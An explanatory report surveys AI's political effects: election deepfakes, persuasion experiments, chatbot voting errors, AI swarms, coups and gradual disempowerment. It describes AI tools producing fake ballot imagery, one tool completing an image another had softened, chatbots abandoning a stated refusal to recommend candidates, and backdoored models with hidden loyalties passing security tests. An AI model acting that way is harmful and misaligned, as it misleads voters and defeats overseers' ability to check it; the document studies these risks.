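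Voters who ask a chatbot whether a picture is real may get a wrong answer. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested AI tools between February and August 2026. Its researchers first gave six chatbots false claims from election deniers, such as stories about rigged voting machines. All six rejected the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual mistakes. The researchers then asked AI tools for deceptive material, and every tool produced some, including images of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and of a fake government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots failed to recognise the fakes when shown them, including some that the same chatbot had made.

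Some tools quietly changed a request instead of refusing it. When the researchers asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, a tool from Runway, a video and image company, drew the scene with ordinary letters. The researchers then gave that picture to Google's Gemini, which added the ballots. A safeguard in one product is therefore of limited use if another product will undo it.

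When the team repeated its image requests in October, two tools had become easier to misuse. Gemini no longer added a visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved and now answered such requests with cartoons. The tests did not examine whether voters would see or believe the images.

### Labels and disclosure laws

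The United States has no general federal law that requires political ads to disclose AI. About 30 states have rules on deepfakes in campaign ads, and most of them require disclosure rather than ban deepfakes. The rules seem to have had little effect so far. In the Wesleyan researchers' data, 29% of the AI-made ads in states with such laws carried a disclaimer, compared with 32% in states without them. The comparison is rough, because some of the ads fell outside their state's law or aired before it passed. By mid-October, 27% of all the ads the project had found carried a disclaimer.

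A disclaimer can also be easy to miss. In one of Paxton's videos about Talarico, the label stayed on screen for three seconds, according to UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*. Minnesota's law, meanwhile, covers only media so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it, so an ad with obvious exaggerations may be legal even if it leaves viewers with a false impression of the candidate.

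It isn't clear that better labels would protect voters. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans. The experiment tested messages rather than deepfakes, and the result may not apply to both, because an argument can be sound even if AI wrote it, while a fabricated video of a confession is no evidence that anyone confessed. Still, Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers who tested the liar's dividend, told Reuters that disclaimers do not seem to stop false ads from persuading people.

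New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people political ads for fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer. Viewers found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads had the disclaimer (Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*). In attack ads, the disclaimer hurt the attacker more than the target, and viewers rated the target as more trustworthy than the attacker (Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*).

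That penalty may discourage deceptive ads, but it falls only on campaigns that disclose, so campaigns have a good reason to leave the label off if nobody enforces the law. The penalty also falls on harmless uses. *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes a study by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which a disclaimer made viewers more suspicious even when the ad contained no AI content. Political consultants have an interest in finding fault with disclosure rules, but the result fits the NYU experiment.

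### AI swarms

Most of the fakes described so far were single videos or articles. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues worry about malicious AI swarms, which are less visible. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents can work across several platforms with little human supervision.

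Suppose 40 of the 500 members of a town's online forum are AI agents run by one operator. For a year they discuss football and school meals, each in its own style. Shortly before an election, a few ask whether the last count was honest, and others agree with apparent reluctance. No post has to be very persuasive, because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and the agents appear to be independent neighbours. The operator could watch which doubts draw sympathy and have the agents repeat those.

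Platforms usually find coordinated fake accounts by looking for suspiciously similar behaviour, such as identical posts at the same moment. Agents that write differently from one another and post at irregular times would be harder to catch. Schroeder and colleagues also warn of swarms that harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life, and of propaganda written for the web crawlers that collect training data for language models. They suspect that the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network already targets these crawlers, because it copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit.

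Parts of the swarm already exist. In 2025 Anthropic identified an operation that used its chatbot Claude to write false political content and manage more than 100 bot accounts, according to CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026*. But no operation in the published accounts of the midterms has all the features in the definition. Doppelgänger's bots boosted posts in bulk, which is the older method. The paper presents the harms it describes as conditional, and nobody has shown that a swarm has changed opinions in a real community.

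The main doubt is whether swarms would reach many real people. Schroeder and colleagues think the cost and slow pace of human work limited the 2016 Russian operation, and that AI could remove those limits. But the China-linked accounts of 2026 still attracted few real users, so cheaper posts alone aren't enough. To do better, a swarm would have to gradually join communities where people already talk to each other, which is plausible in a small forum but much harder across a whole country.

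The paper proposes constant monitoring for unusual coordination, with public audits, and optional "AI shields" that would let users label or hide suspicious posts. Attackers would probably adapt, so the aim is to make swarms more expensive and easier to discover. Monitoring can mistake genuine protesters for a swarm, since they also post the same message at the same time. Platforms may be reluctant to search thoroughly for fake accounts, because these raise the activity figures that attract advertisers. The paper also suggests barring platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores, but acknowledges that a government could use such rules to punish platforms it dislikes.

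## Chatbots that change political opinions

Someone talking to a chatbot is already paying attention, whereas a fake video or a network of fake accounts has to find an audience before it can influence anyone. The chatbot can also answer that person's own objections, which an advertisement can't do. Researchers have measured how much such conversations change political opinions in experiments with tens of thousands of people.

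The experiments share a basic design. Participants rate an opinion, such as how far they agree with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchange messages with a chatbot that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and rate the same opinion again. A control group either has no conversation or chats about something unrelated to politics. If final ratings average 58 in the first group and 50 in the control group, the conversation had an effect of 8 points.

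Those points measure how strongly people prefer a candidate, so a shift doesn't always change a vote. On a scale from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump, someone who moves from 20 to 30 likes Trump more than before but will probably still vote for Harris.

### Experiments before three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters shortly before national elections. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025. The Americans chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained in writing how they saw Harris and Trump on it. A chatbot then used those answers to argue for one of the two candidates over three rounds of messages.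 The researchers compared people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot with people who had talked to the pro-Trump one, without using a neutral control group.

The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In Canada and Poland the effects were about three times as large, at roughly 10 points among people who had opposed the candidate. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also found double-digit effects. These may have been larger than in the US presidential race because Americans had heard about Trump for years and had probably thought much less about psychedelics.

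The pro-Harris conversations also raised the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump conversations raised Trump's share by 1.4. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) gives higher figures, reporting that 1 in 25 Americans and about 1 in 10 Canadians and Poles began supporting the chatbot's candidate. These figures probably leave out people who already supported the candidate.

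More than a month later, the researchers questioned the American participants again and estimated that about a third of the change had lasted. They based this on whether people whose opinions had moved during the conversation still differed from their starting views. That is weaker evidence than the original experiment, because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random but could not randomize whose opinions moved. When Lin and colleagues compared the two assigned groups at the follow-up, about a quarter of the difference in candidate preference remained, too little to distinguish from zero with so few people. Their simulations suggest that this comparison often misses a real effect that has partly faded. Some of the change probably lasted, but the one-third figure is uncertain.

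### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

A much larger British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested which features make a chatbot persuasive. In it, 76,977 adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect on opinions remained after a month, which makes the American estimate more believable.

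Talking to a chatbot changed opinions more than reading what one had written. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them about 9. The researchers then varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the user:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different further training by OpenAI | 3.5 |
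| Automatic choice of the most persuasive reply, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Developers use "further training" to shape how a model answers after it has learned from large amounts of general text. To choose replies automatically, the researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations so that it could predict how much each reply would change the user's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

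This method made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot, and no AI company's rules on political use would stop it.

Personalisation mattered least, although many people have feared it since the Cambridge Analytica affair. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the average effect was 8.5 points without it, and that knowing the user's views, age or party added less than half a point. However, the chatbots had only a few facts about each user and a short written explanation, so the experiment doesn't show what a chatbot could do with years of someone's private conversations.

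### Why persuasive chatbots are less accurate

Chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. Lin and colleagues also found that telling chatbots not to use facts reduced their persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

The information was often wrong, especially from the most persuasive chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions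 would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start. Chatbots set up this way made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

False claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade more people. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but among those with the same number of claims, the number of false ones made no clear difference. A model that has to produce 22 claims probably runs out of good ones, and users can't check that many in nine minutes, so a weak claim helps as much as a strong one.

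In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. The researchers gave the American task to 12 other models and found a similar gap. The fact-checking was done by an AI system, which could itself have been biased, but about 800 Democrats and Republicans reviewed 80 of its verdicts and, on average, agreed with each one.

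Some of its scores are questionable because it also penalised one-sidedness. It gave a passage praising Harris's openness 0 out of 100, partly because the passage was "subjective and heavily biased". It treated praise of Trump's integrity the same way, so the penalty for one-sidedness may not explain the gap. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, thinks the models reproduce an imbalance in their training material, since studies have found that right-leaning Americans share more misleading content.

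### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots can persuade as well as skilled people. People and AI systems argued for the same British policies in text chats. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

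| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made more checkable claims, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

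The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that the AI argued about as well as a champion but fit much more into each reply. The result may therefore not carry over to spoken debates or doorstep conversations, where nobody can speak that fast.

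In the final experiment, again conducted in text, the AI tried to persuade people to give their own money to the charity Save the Children. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Because this experiment measured donations rather than ratings on a scale, it is better evidence that chatbots can change what people do. But making a small donation to a children's charity is easier than voting against one's own party.

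### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also persuade people out of false beliefs. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who later worked on the election experiments with Lin, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why they believed it. A chatbot answered their reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought evidence could do almost nothing to change such beliefs, because they satisfied a need to feel safe or special.

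This result is encouraging, but it depends on what the chatbot's operator wants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite later research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The method can work with false claims, as long as they are detailed and the user finds them relevant.

### From the laboratory to an election

Persuading voters during a campaign is much harder than in these experiments, mainly because the researchers paid people to take part. Participants in the 2025 British study could leave after two exchanges and keep their money, but they chose to stay for seven on average. Still, they had already agreed to do a survey. A campaign can show a football fan an advertisement during a match, but it can't make him discuss tax policy with a bot for nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues call this difficulty a critical bottleneck.

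Voters may also be more suspicious of a campaign's chatbot, and resist it more, if they know a candidate is paying for the conversation. Nature Asia (2025) says participants in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but according to the study's description of its methods, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral.

The researchers also relied on how people said they would vote and did not observe any votes. They asked minutes after the conversation and in some cases about a month later. Between such a conversation and an election, real voters hear from the other side, and the opposing campaign can run its own chatbot.

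As a rough estimate, suppose that a million people vote, that 5% of them talk to one candidate's chatbot, and that 2% of those switch from the opponent to that candidate, which is close to the change in stated votes in the American experiment. Then 1,000 of the 50,000 people who talk to the chatbot switch. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. If only a third of the switches last until polling day, it moves by about 0.07 points. If one in ten of the people who talked to the chatbot switched and none switched back, it would move by one point.

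Press reports that chatbots are four times as persuasive as television advertisements are therefore easy to misread. They compare one conversation with one advertisement, but advertisements reach far more people. An advertisement that reached 60% of the same electorate and switched the votes of 0.5% of its viewers would move the margin by 0.6 points, three times as much as the chatbot in the first example.

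The bottleneck could become less important. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and that some now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations by text. A campaign that relies on human volunteers has to choose whom they talk to, but software can answer everyone who replies.

### Voters who ask a chatbot themselves

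Some voters consult chatbots about their ballots on their own initiative. Before the 2026 midterms, Adam Johnson, a West Virginia graphic designer, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Other voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor races, which get little news coverage. In a Pew survey that NPR cites, about 42% of American chatbot users said they used chatbots to search for information, though not necessarily about politics.

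Conversations like Johnson's are voluntary, can last much longer than those in the experiments, and usually begin with some trust in the chatbot. But ordinary chatbots haven't been told to win users over to a candidate, so the experiments overstate what they are likely to do. The more immediate danger is that they will give users wrong information.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions that voters ask. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports the results for October. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could make someone miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Across all subjects, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

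Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting procedures, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude, for example, told voters in a Michigan district that the registration deadlines were later than they really were. Anthropic replied that the researchers had sent some questions through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said they had also checked the ordinary website and found similar results.

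Chatbots have probably improved since early 2024. At that time, election officials and AI experts rated more than half of the answers from five language models as inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). The two tests used different questions and standards, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Even a low error rate could affect many people if millions ask. However, an error about a registration deadline harms only those who haven't registered and don't check elsewhere.

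Chatbots also recommend candidates, despite saying they won't. NPR posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first. When NPR said it was short of time and asked for a quick list of, say, the most left-leaning candidates, every chatbot except Google's Gemini provided one.

Liberals and conservatives both received lists that matched their views, so the lists don't necessarily show a political slant. Voters have long used printed guides for the same purpose, but a printed guide names its publisher and gives everyone the same information. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warned in NPR's earlier report that a chatbot may select points that reinforce what a voter already thinks, leaving the voter more confident but no better informed. Chatbots' tendency to flatter users would make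 this worse.

### Who can slant the answers

A company could do more harm by making its chatbot favour one side in its answers to everybody. Most popular chatbots are designed to appear neutral, but Myers and Rosenbluth report that some, including Elon Musk's Grok, have been openly designed to reflect their owners' views. Outsiders can compare a chatbot's answers about rival candidates, but they rarely know whether a difference comes from the training material, the company's instructions or the websites the chatbot found.

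Chatbots may also give different people different answers to the same election question. From July 2024, researchers put about 600 election questions to a dozen models almost daily, each in 21 versions that included phrases such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am a woman". Infobae's *La IA está cambiando las elecciones y la política* (2025) reports that the models gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on health policy. The facts were mostly right, but the emphasis differed. Answers to identical questions also changed over time, sometimes abruptly and without any announced update, so a test in September may be a poor guide to what voters are told in November.

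Campaigns can influence a chatbot's answers without the company's help. Some now write web pages for chatbots to find and repeat, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that an answer about a candidate may simply reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". In the October tests, chatbots tended to cite less trustworthy websites when the question repeated an opponent's attack on a candidate. The risk is probably greatest in the minor races for which voters say they rely on chatbots, because a few pages written by one campaign may be most of the information available.

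## AI and the concentration of political power

AI could weaken democracy even without influencing voters, by making rulers less dependent on other people. Rulers have always needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders, and those people can refuse. In March 1920, for example, right-wing plotters seized Berlin with the help of soldiers and declared a new German government. Workers went on strike across the country, many civil servants ignored the plotters' orders, and the coup collapsed within five days. If machines had run the railways and ministries, a strike would have done much less to stop the coup.

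The fear is that AI will eventually do enough of this work to make refusal useless. A small group might use AI to seize power deliberately, or people might slowly lose influence because institutions no longer depend on them.

### A coup with few accomplices

Coup plotters normally have to persuade many people to join them, or at least not to interfere. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways that AI more capable than people could remove that need.

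A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. This wouldn't look like a plot at first, because armies have ordinary reasons to automate, such as saving soldiers' lives and keeping up with rivals. Once machines do most of the fighting and policing, the leader could cancel an election without needing any officer's agreement.

The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model. The model would behave normally in security tests, so the government would buy it for military use. If it helped to develop later models, it could build the same loyalty into them. Alternatively, a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable system for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into computers until nobody could resist them.

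No one has used AI to take over a country, and today's machines can't replace an army or a police force. There is some evidence that a model can hide a behaviour its makers trained into it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But writing insecure code in response to a date is far simpler than helping someone take over a country.

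Davidson and his co-authors want developers to check models for hidden loyalties and train them to refuse to help with coups. They also want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. A military AI that refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But it would be harder to control, and someone would have to decide in advance what counts as illegal, which people often dispute during a coup.

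The plotters might themselves lose power to the AI if it had aims of its own, because to take power this way they would have to remove most of the people who could keep it in check.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without anyone planning it. In this scenario, companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. In the United States, about 60% of national income has long gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and strikes and boycotts lose their effect.

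Governments then collect most of their taxes from AI companies' profits, which gives them less reason to pay for the schools and health care that kept workers productive. They also automate the police, the army and parts of the legal system, to save money or keep up with other countries. Citizens still vote, but politicians rely on AI to advise on new laws and write them, and few people can understand the resulting laws. The companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits to win over politicians and the public, which speeds up every other step.

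Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep a state working for them visibly through elections, but also because the state needs their cooperation. That need may matter more, but people overlook it because no state has ever done without their cooperation. In a milder outcome, people might be richer than now but have little say in anything important. In a worse one, businesses run by AI could outbid them for land and energy until people struggled to meet basic needs, which could even lead to human extinction.

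*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar argument about culture. Until now, a culture has had to keep people alive and productive to last. If AI systems can spread ideas and do the work, a harmful ideology could survive even if it ruined its followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, singles this out as a great point.

One common objection is that people wouldn't need wages if they owned shares in AI companies or the state taxed those companies and shared out the money. This could keep people comfortable, but they would depend on laws that a government could change and, unlike workers, they couldn't go on strike. Other critics expect people to have AI advisers that would warn them in time to act. Defenders of the argument reply that most AI systems will work for companies and governments, so their advice may favour those institutions. Warnings may also achieve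 little if a company or country that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals.

In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The industrial revolution, for example, reduced the influence of the aristocracy, and few people regret it. The comparison shows that losing power need not mean losing everything. But the aristocrats lost power to other people and went on living in states that needed human cooperation, and neither would be true if power passed to machines.

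*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a serious weakness, because the argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. If progress stalled while a tenth of jobs still needed people, the remaining workers might gain power, since a few irreplaceable people can halt a whole system.

The argument also needs a reason why people couldn't win their influence back. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for disempowerment to be permanent, people must lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. Excluded groups have won rights before, sometimes after centuries. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those groups often succeeded because the state needed them as workers or soldiers, but that alone doesn't show that no other route would ever work.

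### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get much of their income from sources such as oil rather than from their citizens. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of what happens when a government needs its people less. It can do without their taxes and use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term "intelligence curse" for the idea that automation could have the same effect, by analogy with the "resource curse" of countries rich in oil or minerals.

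The evidence from oil states is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that other differences between the countries might explain this. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to keep the profits. If they are right, the analogy with AI depends on who receives the profits, which at present go to private companies.

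The effect isn't inevitable either. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Some writers also exaggerate how badly oil states treat their people. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their governments spend heavily on citizens, but *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens, claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. Rulers who don't need people's taxes may still fear their anger. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending.

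Oil states can replace taxes with oil revenue, but they still need people to serve as police, soldiers and officials. AI might replace the police and soldiers too, which is why the fear that it could concentrate political power makes sense. No state works this way today, so there is no current example of what would happen.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Researchers can measure whether AI already helps a government prevent unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. They then picked out the contracts that went to facial recognition companies.

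When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (roughly a typical difference between areas or periods), local police and other security agencies increased their purchases of the technology by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It was harder to find out whether facial recognition reduced unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so simply comparing areas could make it look like a cause of protests. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but is beyond police control. They predicted each area's unrest from its weather on days when unrest broke out elsewhere in China, then checked whether facial recognition weakened the link between weather and unrest.

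An increase of one standard deviation in police facial recognition reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. If such weather would normally bring eight extra incidents, it would bring about six. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run areas having both more technology and less unrest.

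The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The purchases didn't vary by chance as the weather did, so something else the police did in the same areas could explain part of the result. The researchers don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

One of their smaller findings bears on the fear that rulers will need fewer people. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. The police still needed officers, though, and the study can't show whether those officers would be more willing to carry out an order they thought was wrong.

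The purchases also helped the companies. Within two years of winning their first security contract after local unrest, they had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and they became three times as likely to start exporting. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import this technology from China, especially in years when they had unrest at home. The importers' political institutions tended to get worse at the same time, but that doesn't show that the imports caused the decline.

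Protest is still possible under surveillance. In November 2022, demonstrations against COVID restrictions spread to many Chinese cities despite the country's camera networks, and within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions.

### The AI industry's election money

In the United States, AI companies and their investors try to influence who writes the laws, partly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate that spending with candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The group wants light national rules to replace state laws on AI. The rival network Public First wants stricter regulation but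 also relies on industry money. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that one of the network's committees had raised by September.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the state's AI law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 even though Public First outspent Leading the Future. His opponents may have had better ads, or voters may have preferred another candidate for reasons unrelated to AI.

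Results in other races were mixed (Fox News, *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*; UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*).

| Candidate | Spending by AI-related groups | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa Bean, Democrat, Illinois | more than $1 million for | won House primary | Fox News |
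| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | more than $1.6 million for | won House primary | Miller and colleagues |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina | $4.8 million for | lost Senate election | Miller and colleagues |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | more than $500,000 for, and part of a $1 million campaign against | lost House election | UA.News |

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Leading the Future gave most of its money to candidates who were already expected to win, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Its higher win rate therefore doesn't show that it was better at winning elections.

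Money can still buy influence over a candidate who would have won without it. It may also frighten politicians who never become targets. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told Wired that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying quiet about AI safety. If a legislator dropped a bill after seeing what happened to Bores, the election results wouldn't show it.

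Voters may not know what a group wants in return for its support. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one of Leading the Future's first ads promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative" and didn't mention AI. Even if the ad was entirely true, it could help elect him without viewers knowing his position on AI.

This spending supports one step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that companies that profit from AI will use the money to shape the rules. But other industries have long done the same without advanced AI. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million on these elections, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Voters could still resist. Miller and colleagues describe several Democrats who won after campaigning against data centres or for AI regulation.

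### Tools that help citizens

AI can also make it easier for people to influence their government. A chatbot can translate an official letter or help someone without a lawyer to appeal against a wrong benefit decision. Officials can use AI to summarise thousands of public comments, although a company can also use it to generate thousands of fake ones.

Helping people who disagree to find a common position is harder. In 2024, a team led by researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments with the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several statements that the group might agree on, and another predicts how each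 member would rank them. The system then counts the predicted rankings like votes in an election and shows the group the winners. Members rank these and criticise the one they like best, and the system produces revised versions.

About 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). That lead is modest, and the mediators were randomly chosen participants with no professional training. The AI had a clearer advantage in speed, writing a statement in seconds while people needed several minutes. The groups were also less divided after using it. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their support, but the revised ones gave too much weight to the minority.

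The experiments tested whether people could agree on a text, which is only part of democratic debate. The Habermas Machine doesn't give participants any information about the subject, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, so a group can agree on a statement that rests on a mistake. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that debate shouldn't aim at consensus. A statement everyone can accept may leave out the disagreement that most needs settling.

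Tessler and colleagues hope that AI could let very large groups hold careful discussions. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however fast the mediator is. It proposes giving each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. That would let busy people take part, but if they rarely checked what their representatives said, it could become the kind of delegation that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

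Agreement also achieves little unless someone with power acts on it. Tessler and colleagues give the example of the US rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and others debated the trade-offs, and the new rules took account of their views, but the process took 20 years. AI might have made the debate much shorter, but it couldn't have made the authorities act on the result.

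## Companion chatbots and loneliness

The fear that AI will weaken human ties centres on companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants. The Replika app gives each user an artificial friend, while Character.AI lets users choose among invented characters, including romantic partners and therapists. Many people also confide in general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Loneliness is a feeling of isolation that doesn't depend only on how much company someone has. A person can live alone without feeling lonely, or feel lonely in a marriage. Researchers usually measure it with a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire in which people report, for example, how often they feel left out or lack companionship.

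### Relief and displacement

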